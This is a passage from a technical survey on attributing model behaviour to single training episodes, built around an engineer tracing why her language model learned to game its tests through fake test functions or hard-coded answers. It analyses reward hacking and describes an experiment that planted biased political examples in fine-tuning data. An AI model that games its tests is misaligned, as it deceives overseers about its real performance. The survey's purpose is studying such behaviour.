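Rege uses the two-armed bandit with two rounds to show how badly replay can mislead. The learner starts with a 0.25 probability of pulling A, which always gives a reward. In the first round it pulls A, and a step size of (ln 3)/4, about 0.27, raises that probability to exactly 0.5. For the second round, the proof requires only a step size above 1 and a lever B that gives a reward almost as reliably as A. A step size of 1.5 and a 90% chance of a reward from B are enough. Under the same update rule as before, a reward from B lowers the log-odds of A by the step size divided by the probability of pulling B, and an unrewarded pull changes nothing.

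| Second round | Final probability of A, first pull at full weight | Final probability of A, first pull at zero weight | Chance under the original policy | Chance under the altered policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls A, reward | 0.953 | 0.993 | 50% | 25% |
| Pulls B, reward | 0.047 | 0.043 | 45% | 67.5% |
| Pulls B, no reward | 0.500 | 0.250 | 5% | 7.5% |

Expected replay uses the original policy's probabilities for both learners. The final probability of A then averages 0.5226 with the first pull and 0.5282 without it, an effect of −0.0056. Learning from a rewarded pull of A appears to have made A slightly less likely. This is because the learner without the first pull still has a 0.25 probability of choosing A. It divides its second step by this smaller probability, so a second rewarded pull of A moves it further.

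If the altered learner collects its own data, it pulls A in the second round only a quarter of the time. It usually pulls B, gets a reward and ends up strongly favoring B. Its final probability of A averages 0.2960, so the effect of the first pull is 0.5226 − 0.2960 = +0.2266. The slopes in Rege's theorem have the same signs. Expected replay contributes −0.010 and the correction contributes +0.236, for a total of +0.226.

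Rege's main text illustrates the reversal with an unrewarded pull, but such a pull has no effect under the paper's update rule. The proof, like the example here, uses a rewarded pull. It also depends on very large steps, since one reward in the second round moves the learner from 0.5 to 0.953. The theorem therefore shows that reversals can happen, but not how often.

In the same bandit, the averaging rule makes a large difference. In 25% of runs, the first round is a rewarded pull of A, which has an effect of +0.227 on the final probability of A. In 67.5% it is a rewarded pull of B, with an effect of −0.068, and in the remaining 7.5% it is an unrewarded pull of B, which has no effect. Weighted by frequency, the positive and negative effects nearly cancel. The slot average, taken over everything that can happen in the first round, is therefore only 0.011, about a twentieth of the effect of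 the rewarded pull of A that actually occurred.

The average effect of a kind of episode depends on how one describes the kind. The average is 0.227 for "a rewarded pull of A" and 0.012 for "a rewarded pull". The engineer could have the same problem if she treats fake test functions and hard-coded answers as one kind, because the two exploits might push the model in different directions.

### When logged data are enough

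Regenerating data takes a lot of compute, but Rege proves that even unlimited frozen-data replay doesn't, in general, contain enough information to work out the correction without it. The proof assumes the analyst knows the probability of every possible continuation of the original run and, for each continuation, the final result at every possible weight of the episode.

The counterexample has two rounds. After the first, the learner's state is w − 1, where w is the episode's weight, so the state is 0 at full weight (w = 1). The second round produces a 1 with probability σ(γ(w − 1)) and otherwise a 0, and this number is the final measurement. Here σ is the logistic function, and the constant γ sets how strongly the probability depends on the learner's state.

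With the episode at full weight, the second round is a fair coin toss for every γ. When a fixed continuation is replayed, the result is the number in the log whatever the episode's weight, so replays give the same information for every γ. But setting the weight to zero changes the average result from 0.5 to 0.12 if γ = 2, and to 0.88 if γ = −2. Data from the original system therefore can't distinguish an episode that raised the average result by 0.38 from one that lowered it by 0.38.

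The missing ingredient is how later data respond to a changed learner. In language-model training an engineer may know this, because she has the policy and can compute the probability it gives to any answer. Rege shows that the conditional average can be recovered from the original system's data if the learner affects the future only through its choice of actions. The prompts and rewards may depend on what has happened so far, but not directly on the learner's weights. The probability of a continuation under the altered policy is then its original probability times

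Λ = Π over later actions of π_altered(action) / π_original(action)

In the bandit, this ratio is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 when the learner pulls A in the second round and 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 when it pulls B. Multiplying the original chances in the table by these ratios gives the altered learner's chances, which we can use to compute the regenerated average of 0.2960 without running the altered learner.

The result also requires that the analyst know the update rule and be able to evaluate the altered final model, and that the original policy have some chance of producing every continuation the altered one could produce. Training on a shuffled list of coding problems with automatic tests seems to meet these conditions. A run in which human testers try the current model and then write harder prompts may not, because the prompts would depend on the model in a way nobody has specified. Rege proves that this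 kind of unknown dependence makes recovery impossible in general.

"Logged data" here also means the full distribution of continuations from the same history, but the engineer has only one continuation. Even if she had many, the product Λ would vary too much over a long run for reweighting to be practical. Suppose a single later round contains 100,000 tokens, and the altered policy makes each of them 1% more or 1% less likely, at random. The average of Λ is 1 but its variance is about 22,000, so she would need roughly 22,000 reweighted continuations to match the precision of one regenerated continuation. The theorem establishes what could be learned from the data in principle, but for long runs regeneration probably still takes less compute.

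### Small updates and long runs

Replay might still be a good approximation if each update is small, because one episode then barely changes the policy that collects the later data. For the two-armed bandit, Rege proves a bound on the difference between the two slopes. If the probability of A always stays between c and 1 − c, every step size is at most c/(1 − c), and the measurement is the final probability of A, then with a constant step size η and N rounds remaining,

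|conditional target − expected replay| ≤ N² η² / (16 c³)

For a fixed number of rounds, the gap shrinks in proportion to η². The episode's effect shrinks only in proportion to η, so replay becomes accurate as the steps get smaller.

The condition that the number of rounds is fixed matters because the bound on the gap grows with the number of rounds remaining. With η = 0.001 and c = 0.1, the same argument limits the replay effect to 0.0025. The bound on the gap is about 0.00006 with one round remaining, which is negligible by comparison. With ten rounds it is 0.006, already more than the effect, and with a thousand it is 62.5, which is useless because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The real gap could be much smaller than these bounds. But people who use smaller steps often train for more rounds, and if halving η means doubling N, the bound does not shrink.

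Rege's paper is theoretical. It mainly analyzes this bandit and includes no experiments on language models. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence from small control tasks. They test two formulas for predicting the effect of removing data, one of which corrects for changes in future data. They compare both with the average results of real retraining with regenerated data. On two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, they removed random sets of 4,096 time steps and retrained 32 times for each set. The correction made almost no difference. On Ant, the rank correlation with the real effects was 0.191 without the correction and 0.192 with it. On HalfCheetah, it was 0.218 either way.

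On FrozenLake, a small navigation game, they removed single items, and the correction raised the ordinary correlation from 0.461 to 0.687. The standard error of the lower figure was 0.161, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The learning rate on FrozenLake was 50 times that on the robots, which fits Rege's result, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

These tests are weak evidence that later data rarely matter. They covered only two rounds of training, which gave the altered policy little chance to change the data it learned from. On the robots, both formulas also missed most of the variation in the real effects, so a moderate contribution from changed data could have gone unnoticed. Liu and colleagues leave open when this contribution becomes dominant. Replay could be seriously wrong in a language-model run where one early exploit leads to many others, and neither the theorem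 nor these experiments rule that out.

### An average near zero and a decisive episode

The expected effect may not answer the engineer's original question. An episode could be the reason her model games its tests and still have an average effect near zero, if removing it would prevent gaming in some runs and cause it in others. In Dawid and Musio's terms, she is asking about the cause of an observed effect, and they argue that such questions need counterfactuals.

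An average over all histories can differ greatly from one that holds her run's history fixed. Suppose removing the first exploit lowers the chance of gaming by 80 percentage points after one history in forty and has no effect after the other thirty-nine. The average over all histories is 2 points. If her run had the sensitive history, the conditional average is 80 points, which correctly singles out her episode.

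A large conditional average also limits how much the coupling can matter. Let a be the share of continuations that end in gaming with the episode, and b the share without it. Among the continuations that game with the episode, the fraction that would have been honest without it must lie between

(a − b)/a and (1 − b)/a

with the lower limit raised to 0 and the upper limit reduced to 1 where necessary. With a = 52% and b = 50%, this gives the range of 4% to 96% from the 1,000-draw example. With a = 90% and b = 10%, it is 89% to 100%. She could then say that her model would probably have been honest without the episode, and she would not need to specify any shared draws.

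How much the shared history helps depends partly on when the episode occurred. If it was in the final batch, no draws remain after the update, so on a deterministic machine the conditional average equals the per-run effect. If it was at step 30 of 150, another 120 rounds of random sampling follow, and they may affect the result more than the episode does. Suppose 60% of continuations end in gaming with the episode and 55% without it. The probability that a run that gamed with the episode would not have gamed without it could then be anywhere from 8% to 75%. Sampling more continuations would make the 60% and 55% more precise but would not narrow that range much. Narrowing it requires a further assumption about how the runs with and without the episode correspond. Dawid and Musio conclude that such assumptions can make the answer less arbitrary but cannot, in general, make it fully determinate.

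## The change in the whole distribution of outcomes

If an episode doubles the chance of a model that games every test, from 1% of runs to 2%, the average rate of gaming rises by at most one percentage point. The engineer will release one model, so the episode has doubled her risk of releasing a very bad one, but she could easily dismiss such a small change in the average. The average can also stay the same when the distribution of outcomes changes.

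### Two sets of runs with the same average

Suppose the engineer trains several hundred continuations from the weights saved just before the update. With the episode at full weight, the disposition scores cluster around 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With the episode at zero weight, 30% of the continuations end near 1 and 70% end near 0. An episode could have this effect if it taught the model early to use the exploit only on problems it couldn't solve. Without the episode, a run might discover the exploit later and use it everywhere, or never discover it.

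| | With the episode | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Runs with a score above 0.5 | almost none | 30% |
| Typical lowest score in five runs | 0.24 | near 0 |

The expected effect is zero, but the episode still matters for what she should do next. If she trains once and releases the model untested, removing the episode gives her a 30% chance of releasing one that games almost everything. If she can train five models and keep the most honest one, removing the episode helps, because there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the five will end near 0.

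This can only happen with a graded score. In the earlier example with 1,000 random draws, each model either had the disposition or lacked it, so the share that had it determined the whole distribution. For such a yes-or-no outcome, the distributional effect adds no information beyond the expected effect.

### Distributional training data attribution

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* treats training as a procedure that turns a dataset into a distribution over models. The influence of an example is then the change in the distribution of outcomes when someone removes it. To turn this change into a number, one has to choose what to compare. Three options are

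mean influence: E[Y(1, u)] − E[Y(0, u)]

variance influence: Var[Y(1, u)] − Var[Y(0, u)]

Wasserstein influence: ∫₀¹ |Q₁(q) − Q₀(q)| dq

where Q₁(q) is the score below which a share q of the runs with the episode fall, and Q₀(q) is the same for the runs without it. The integral is the simplest version of the Wasserstein distance. To compute it from two equally large sets of runs, sort each set by score, match the lowest with the lowest and so on upwards, and average the gaps.

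In the example, if every run with the episode scored exactly 0.30, the Wasserstein calculation would pair 70% of those runs with runs at 0 and 30% with runs at 1. The distance would be 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.42, and the actual spread of 0.05 reduces it to about 0.39. The variance is 0.0025 with the episode and 0.21 without it. None of these measures depends on a coupling, because the engineer can estimate each distribution from its own set of seeds. The pairing is only a step in the arithmetic and doesn't imply that paired runs share random draws.

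The choice of measure can change which example counts as the most influential. In a one-dimensional regression in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, one training example has the largest mean influence and a different one has the largest Wasserstein influence. This could happen if a point alone in a gap in the data forces every fitted curve to pass near it. Without the point, some curves would pass above its position and others below, so the average prediction might stay the same while the spread grew. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the paper also identifies training images that change the variance of a measurement but hardly change its mean.

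*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. When these models were retrained repeatedly on ArtBench2, an image dataset, deleting the images with the highest attribution scores shifted the distribution of trained models more than deleting the same number at random. This is only indirect evidence about single examples, because a group can shift the distribution even if no single member does so noticeably.

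Researchers who accept the distributional view often still test only the mean. *LoRIF* follows the distributional view in its leave-one-out experiment on GPT2-small, but averages each measured effect over 50 seeds before comparing it with the predictions. An example that only widened the spread of results across seeds would therefore count as having no influence.

### Attribution scores as random quantities

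Two years before *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh argued in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) that attribution scores are random. They treat a trained model as a draw from a posterior, a probability distribution over weights given the training data, and approximate this distribution by training repeatedly. The influence of a training image on a test image is the test image's loss under a model trained without the training image, minus its loss under a model trained with it. Since both models are random draws, the score is random too.

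They used very small datasets so that they could remove every training image in turn. One had 150 images of three MNIST digits and the other had 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. For each dataset, they took the last five checkpoints from each of ten training runs and tested whether the mean effect differed from zero. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a mean so far from zero.

When the initial weights varied, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. When the initial weights were fixed and only the composition of the batches varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. The type of model also mattered. On the digits, with only the batches varying, the average was 0.025 for a two-layer network, 0.370 for a three-layer one and 0.786 for a vision transformer, even though the transformer had slightly fewer trainable parameters than the three-layer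 network. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that noise often hides the influence of a single example. They recommend trusting attribution only for the rare pairs of training and test images whose relationship stays consistent across runs.

These p-values are better as a rough guide to noisiness than as exact error rates. If no image had any effect and the test were well calibrated, they would average 0.5, so an average of 0.692 is suspicious. It is probably this high partly because runs with and without an image shared their initial weights. Much of the randomness then cancels in the mean difference, but the variance formula compares every original run with every altered run and so includes all of it. An image's effect could therefore be fairly consistent between matched runs and still be small compared with the differences between unrelated ones. The test also treats all 2,500 comparisons as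 independent, which has the opposite effect of making p-values too low.

The distributional effect compares the distribution of outcomes with the episode to the distribution without it. Nguyen and colleagues instead study the distribution of the difference between a run with the episode and a run without it. If the two runs use independent draws, the variance of that difference is Var[Y(1, u)] + Var[Y(0, u)], which is positive even when the episode has no effect. They also test only the mean for significance, so their test would find no effect with the engineer's continuations.

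### Why influence functions may describe a distribution

An influence function is a formula that estimates the effect of a training example without retraining. Up to a factor for the size of the dataset, the estimated change in the measurement as the weight w of example j rises is

dY/dw ≈ −∇Yᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓⱼ

Here ℓⱼ is the loss on the example, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the finished model. The usual derivation assumes a convex loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have, so it is unclear why the formula should ever work for them.

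*Distributional Training Data Attribution* offers an explanation that starts from unrolled differentiation, which, like Ilyas and Engstrom's method, computes how the final weights of one run would respond to a small change in w. Adding the predicted response to the actual final weights approximates the model that the run would have produced on the altered dataset. Repeating this for many seeds gives an approximate sample from the altered distribution. The paper then proves that the result of unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function when training is long enough.

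A model with a single weight shows why. Suppose the run has reached the neighbourhood of a minimum where the loss has curvature h, and the example's own loss has slope g there. If s is the sensitivity of the model's weight to w, each gradient step of size η changes it to

s − η(h · s + g)

If ηh is between 0 and 2, s converges to −g/h with repeated steps, which is the influence function in one dimension. This argument concerns only the minimum that the run reached, so it holds even if the loss has others. Different seeds can lead to different minima, each with its own h and g. The paper's result also covers degenerate minima, where the loss is flat in some directions and H has no ordinary inverse.

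The engineer still can't use the approximation to find out whether a run would have reached a different minimum without the episode, because the derivative only shifts each run slightly around the minimum it reached. In her example, removing the episode turns one cluster into two distant ones. A method that makes only small local corrections would probably miss this, even though its result is formally a sample from a distribution.

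The distributional view also affects how to judge influence functions. Earlier studies found that they predict leave-one-out effects badly, but according to the paper, those studies "didn't use enough samples". Nguyen and colleagues, for example, used ten initializations in their main digit experiment and found that none of the methods they tested produced mean scores that correlated with the mean effects of retraining. They attribute this instead to influence functions describing a small local change in the model, whereas retraining changes the whole course of training.

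The concrete-data experiment described earlier, which used hundreds of seeds, favors the explanation based on sample size for that small network. It doesn't rule out the other explanation for larger networks, where removing one example might more often send a run to a different minimum. The paper also reports that when influence functions were used to choose which training data to drop for vision transformers, distributional scores worked better than scores computed with all randomness fixed.

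*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, by Kreer, Wu and colleagues, takes a related approach that avoids inverting H. It replaces the calculation at one set of weights with an average over a posterior near the trained model. If the posterior gives each set of weights a probability proportional to exp(−Σ wᵢℓᵢ), the derivative of the average measurement with respect to wⱼ is −Cov(ℓⱼ, Y). An example has a large influence when models that fit it well tend to score differently on the measurement from models that fit it poorly. This posterior need not match the distribution of models that training runs produce.

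### Influence as the ability to tell runs apart

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines influence by how well someone could guess whether training included an item. The idea comes from differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record in its training data. Suppose a judge sees the score of one finished model and must decide whether its training included the episode. Let α be the share of runs with the episode that the judge mistakes for runs without it, and β the share of runs without the episode that the judge mistakes for runs with it. The trade-off curve f(α) gives the lowest possible β for each α.

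If the episode has no effect on the distribution, the judge can only guess, and f(α) = 1 − α. In the engineer's example, the judge could say "with the episode" for any score between 0.1 and 0.5 and almost never be wrong. The episode's influence by this definition is therefore nearly the largest possible, although its expected effect is zero.

Trade-off curves don't always rank training examples by influence. Panda and colleagues compare two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing, so the mean gain is the same. Someone who will retrain only once might prefer the certain gain, but someone who will retrain 20 times and keep the best model would do better to remove the second example, because the chance of getting the 1-point gain at least once is 88%. The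 two trade-off curves cross, so neither example is more influential at every error rate.

To get a single number, they use a special case that they call Gaussian influence:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(f(α))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If the outcomes with and without an item are two bell curves of equal width, μ is the distance between their centers in standard deviations, and it comes out the same for every α. Its sign gives the direction of the effect.

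Two theorems support this choice. First, if an item has Gaussian influence μ on each of k updates, its influence on the whole sequence is at most √k μ, so 0.05 per update gives at most 1 over 400 updates. Second, the combined trade-off curve approaches that of a Gaussian influence as the number of updates grows, provided that the largest contribution of any one update shrinks to zero and the total approaches a finite value.

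The combined curve describes a judge who sees a separate result from every update. Someone who sees only the final score may know much less, so these results don't show that the final scores themselves have a Gaussian trade-off curve. A single number can also mislead. In the engineer's example, suppose a judge says "without the episode" whenever the score is above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gives μ ≈ +3.5, and a threshold of 0.1 gives μ ≈ −4.5. Neither sign is right, because removing the episode raises the score in some runs and lowers it in others.

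Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so Panda and colleagues estimate it from one. They train on the full dataset and save checkpoints. At each checkpoint they measure how closely the gradient of a test example matches the gradient of a batch that contains the item, then do the same for a batch without it. To reduce the correlation between checkpoints, they subtract the same measurements taken on a second model. They use the two sets of numbers in place of the outcomes with and without the item, and report the value of μ with the largest magnitude over all thresholds. They never train a model without the item, and therefore assume that variation along one run can replace variation between runs.

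The main experiment used supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. The training data combined ordinary instructions and answers with 50 biased examples about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion, which made the model's answers on these subjects more negative. When all the training examples were ranked by influence, the top 20% contained more than 60% of the biased examples about Biden, compared with 44% for LESS, an earlier method that averages gradient similarities. The scores also varied less across three training runs, with an average coefficient of variation 64% lower.

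One of the biased examples, a story about Biden's childhood with a faintly cynical tone, scored 2.64 with their method and only 0.04 with LESS. The average gradient similarity was almost the same with and without the story, but the two sets of similarities had very different tails. The method was only 0.05% better at finding mislabeled images in MNIST, though, than TracIn, which also relies on average gradient similarity.

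Looking beyond the mean can thus help find suspicious data. But the language-model experiment used only ten test questions for each subject, and none of these experiments compared the scores with the distributions that real retraining would produce. A method can be good at finding biased examples without correctly predicting the effect of removing one.

### What the distribution leaves open about one run

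Suppose the engineer's model, which comes from one of the runs with the episode, scores 0.31. Without the episode it would presumably have scored near 0 or near 1, but she can't tell which from the two distributions. Nguyen and colleagues mention the option of treating the existing model as fixed and only the altered model as random. If the altered run's outcome is independent of the random draws in her run, there is a 70% probability that the episode raised her model's score by about 0.31 and a 30% probability that it lowered the score by about 0.69. She therefore could not say whether the episode made this model better or worse.

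She can still put a lower bound on the size of the effect. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average size of the per-run effect that any coupling allows, so a distance of 0.39 means that the episode changed the score by at least 0.39 on average, whichever draws the runs share. In her example the two sets of scores hardly overlap, so almost every run must have changed. A distance of zero would not mean that no run changed. As in the earlier example with independent draws, an episode could switch gaming on in some runs and off in equally many others, which would leave the distribution the same.

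### When the policy collects its own data

These methods were developed for fixed datasets, and none of the papers tests them on reinforcement learning. The definition carries over easily. The engineer can fix the history up to the episode, as she did for the conditional average, train many continuations with and without it, and compare the two sets of scores however she likes. The methods that avoid retraining would need larger changes.

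Unrolled differentiation follows the effect of an episode through the weights, but later episodes consist of discrete tokens. With the random numbers held fixed, a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every token the same and occasionally switches one. An ordinary derivative is zero in the first case and undefined in the second, so it leaves out the data channel. Rege's product rule suggests a remedy. For any smooth function φ of the final score,

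d/dw E[φ(Y)] = E[∂φ(Y)/∂w with later data fixed] + E[φ(Y) · ∂ log P_w(later data)/∂w]

Setting φ(Y) = Y gives the effect on the mean. A φ that rises steeply from 0 to 1 around Y = 0.5 gives approximately the effect on the chance that the model games most of its tests. The second term again corrects for changed data. It could be larger than the first, and estimating it accurately may take many continuations.

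The link to influence functions also depends on training long enough to converge to a minimum of a fixed loss. When the policy collects its own data, the loss changes as the policy does, so there may be no fixed minimum to reach. If an engineer stops training at step 150, while gaming is still spreading, the model is far from converged.

F-INE's theorems have a different problem when applied to a single on-policy episode. In supervised training, an example returns in every pass over the data, so its influence can build up from many small contributions. An on-policy episode usually contributes to only one update or a few, and later affects the run only through the weights and the optimizer's stored state. If the history is fixed and the machine is deterministic, the two versions are certain to have different weights just after the update, so a judge who could see the weights would always guess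 the version correctly. In that case, the composition theorem gives no useful limit on the episode's influence on the final score. The argument for a Gaussian curve also fails, because the influence isn't made up of many small, separate contributions. The effect on the final score depends on whether the rest of training shrinks or amplifies the initial difference.

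## Whether sensitive dependence destroys the effect of one episode

Just after the update that used the fake test function, the engineer's two versions of the model have almost the same weights. If the rest of training shrinks the difference, the episode hardly affects the finished model. If training amplifies it, the episode may change the finished model completely, but a rounding error might do the same. Whether a single episode has a meaningful effect in such chaotic training depends on how the difference grows and on which of the three definitions of influence is used.

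### How updates shrink or amplify a difference

Consider a model with one weight, trained by gradient descent with step size η on a loss with curvature h. If two versions of the model differ by a small amount δ, the slopes at their positions differ by about h · δ. The next update therefore moves them by slightly different amounts, and the difference becomes

(1 − ηh) · δ

In a valley, h is positive, and the two versions move closer together if ηh is less than 2. With ηh = 0.01, about 0.004% of the difference is left after 1,000 updates. In a very steep valley, where ηh is greater than 2, each update jumps so far past the bottom that the difference grows. The difference also grows on a ridge, where h is negative. With ηh = −0.01, it grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 updates.

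With many weights, the curvature becomes the Hessian matrix H, and the difference after several updates is approximately

(I − η_T H_T) · … · (I − η₂ H₂) · (I − η₁ H₁) · δ

where I is the identity matrix. The same difference can shrink in some directions and grow in others. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, study attribution methods built on this product. It assumes that both versions learn from the same later data, so it describes frozen-data replay.

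### The RL-IF recursion

Liu and colleagues extend the product to reinforcement learning with an estimator called RL-IF. Let Δ be the estimated difference in weights that results from removing a sample z. It starts as (η/b) · ∇ℓ(z), where b is the minibatch size and ℓ the loss. In later rounds, each update changes it to

Δ_new = (I − ηH) · Δ_previous + B · Δ_start

B = −(η/b) · Σₓ ∇ℓ(x) ∇log P(x)ᵀ

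where Δ_start is the difference at the start of the round, when the policy collected its data, and P(x) is the probability that the policy produces sample x. The first term is the optimisation effect, which is the same as in supervised learning. The second is the sampling effect. The product of ∇log P(x) and Δ_start gives the relative change in how often the altered policy would produce x, and −(η/b) · ∇ℓ(x) is how far x pushes the weights. Their product, summed over the minibatch, estimates how much the total push changes. At the end of training, RL-IF multiplies Δ by the gradient of the measurement to estimate the change in the outcome.

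A simplified version of the engineer's problem shows how much the sampling term can matter. Suppose the policy has one weight, the log-odds of gaming the tests, and let p be the probability of gaming. Gaming earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the baseline is the mean reward, and the batches are so large that each update is close to its average. The update then adds η · p(1 − p) to the log-odds. The optimisation term leaves any difference between two versions unchanged, because the curvature from rewarded answers cancels the curvature from unrewarded ones. The sampling term brings the total multiplier to

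1 + η · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

which is above 1 while fewer than half of the answers game the tests, and below 1 afterwards.

Let η = 1, and suppose removing an episode when p is 1% lowers the log-odds by 0.01. This lowers the rate of gaming by about 0.01 percentage points. About 108 rounds later, when half the answers in the original run game the tests, the difference in log-odds is 25 times as large, and the rates differ by about 6 percentage points. By the time the original run's rate reaches 99%, the difference in rates is back to about 0.01 points. Removing the episode has delayed the spread of gaming by about one round. The difference grows a lot but in a regular way, so this is not chaos. An estimator without the sampling term would show no growth in the log-odds difference.

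Liu and colleagues also bound the error from leaving out the sampling term. The bound can grow slowly with the number of rounds, but it assumes the step size falls in proportion to the number of rounds since the removal. The example keeps the step size constant, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

### What the accuracy guarantee assumes

RL-IF follows only the first-order effect of the removal. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the final weights is small if, in every round, the step size satisfies

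η · M · Λ̄ ≤ 1 / (number of rounds remaining)

Here M is the number of updates per round, and Λ̄ is a constant that combines the largest curvature of the loss with a limit on how much the data can change with the policy. Under this condition, a difference can grow by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, over the rest of the run. The theorem therefore excludes chaotic training by assumption, and it would not cover the 25-fold growth in the example above. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent without minibatch noise.

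This condition probably fails in one of the paper's test tasks, the walking robot Ant. The largest measured curvature there was about 2,400, and the learning rate was 0.0001. Each round made 20 passes over the data, so it had at least 20 updates. Multiplying the updates, learning rate and curvature gives at least 20 × 0.0001 × 2,400 = 4.8, but the theorem allows at most 1, even with only one round remaining. Ant also used the Adam optimizer, which the theorem doesn't cover. RL-IF may still give useful estimates on Ant, but the evidence for that has to come from retraining tests rather than the theorem.

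### Tiny changes early in supervised training

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how far a small change can spread in supervised learning. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then trained both on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness fixed, so only that change could cause later differences. Some changes were random, and others followed the gradient of an extra minibatch, rescaled to a chosen size. The second kind is closer to removing an episode, which also changes the weights along a gradient.

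In their main experiment, they trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01% of their initial scale was enough to send the two copies to different solutions, and changing a single weight could also do so. The same changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the initial scale still sent the copies to different solutions.

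Two networks can have different weights and behave alike, so Kwok and colleagues used several measures to judge whether the copies had reached different solutions. They measured the distance between the weights and the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of weights. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and a network halfway between them has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is at least 0.8. The researchers also measured the barrier after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's, because reordering doesn't change what a network computes. They then compared how the two networks represent the same images internally. Reordering didn't lower the barriers, and networks with higher barriers had less similar representations. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had probably learned different functions.

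We can't tell from this how much a disposition would change. They chose the length of training so that the networks reached similar accuracy. A barrier also measures the loss of networks whose weights lie between those of the two copies, and nobody would deploy those in-between networks. Two language models with a high barrier between them could game their tests equally often.

The pattern of growth may matter more for attribution. Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially. Growth would have been exponential if each update had kept multiplying the difference by a similar factor. The curves for changes of different sizes were also nearly indistinguishable. If the product of (I − ηH) terms described this training, a change ten times as large would lead to a distance ten times as large. The copies may have quickly reached a typical distance that hardly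 depended on the initial change.

If removing an episode acts in this way, the per-run effect may have little to do with what was in the episode. The engineer could check this by moving the saved weights the same distance in several random directions and continuing training each time. If these changes alter the disposition score as much as removing the episode does, she has no reason to attribute the result to the fake test function.

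Fine-tuning is closer to her case, because reinforcement learning of a language model usually starts from trained weights. Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from random weights. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was more stable than one that learned the tasks in the opposite order. For language models, though, more pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. They compared BERT, a language model, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training, and the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers on two of the language tasks. They saw a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger model, on school mathematics problems.

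All of this evidence comes from supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, the copies can also diverge by producing different episodes, so starting from a pre-trained model doesn't guarantee stability.

### Choices that make training respond smoothly

Some forms of training are much less erratic than others. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) calculated derivatives of a trained model's performance with respect to details of its training. With standard training routines, the derivatives were often infinite and generally of little use, so the researchers devised a test for metasmoothness, meaning whether the model's performance changes smoothly as those details change.

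The test needs three training runs with the same randomness. The first uses the original data, the second changes the data slightly in some direction, and the third changes it twice as much in the same direction. This gives three sets of final weights, θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂. For each weight i, the test checks whether the second step of the change moved it in the same direction as the first, and then averages the results:

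S = Σᵢ dᵢ · sign(θ₁ᵢ − θ₀ᵢ) · sign(θ₂ᵢ − θ₁ᵢ) / Σᵢ dᵢ, where dᵢ = |θ₂ᵢ − θ₀ᵢ|

A weight that goes from 1.00 to 1.02 to 1.04 counts as agreement, and one that goes from 1.00 to 1.02 to 0.99 counts as disagreement. The score is 1 if each weight keeps moving in its original direction, and it would be about 0 if the three runs were as unrelated as runs with different seeds.

Engstrom and colleagues applied the test to a ResNet-9 image classifier on CIFAR-10. Wider networks were smoother, and batch size also affected smoothness. Scaling down the network's final outputs made it smoother, as did placing batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, before the activation functions instead of after them. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones, and derivatives worked much better on them.

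This test slightly changed the pixels of 1,000 training images, so it doesn't directly measure how training responds when an example gets more or less weight. The same paper provides some indirect evidence on that. Using derivatives with respect to example weights to choose instruction data for Gemma-2B raised the model's accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks to 36.7%, from 35.2% with all the data. Ilyas and Engstrom's accurate predictions within one run also relied on smooth training.

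If the engineer switches to a smoother routine afterwards, she gets a different run, in which her episode may have a different effect. The same is true if she switches to deterministic software.

The step size and the amount of remaining training also matter. Deng and colleagues tested first-order predictions in supervised learning by leaving one example out of one update and repeating the rest of the run. On Llama 3.2-1B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.276 at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.665 at 5 × 10⁻⁷. For a small image network, it rose from 0.205 to 0.786 when the learning rate was 100 times smaller. Predictions were also better for examples used near the end of training. According to their analysis, the error added at each update depends on the square of the current difference between the two runs, so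 a tenfold larger difference adds roughly a hundred times as much error.

They also found that the formula has to match the optimizer. For a small convolutional network trained with the AdamW optimizer, a formula derived for plain gradient descent had a correlation of 0.122, while their corrected version reached 0.511. RL-IF is also derived for plain gradient descent, although its language-model experiment used Adam. A poor prediction may therefore come from using the wrong formula, and even a correct formula can fail when the effect is well defined.

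### Large effects in single runs and none on average

The doubling map shows that a chaotic process can have large per-run effects and no average effect. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole-number part:

x → 2x mod 1

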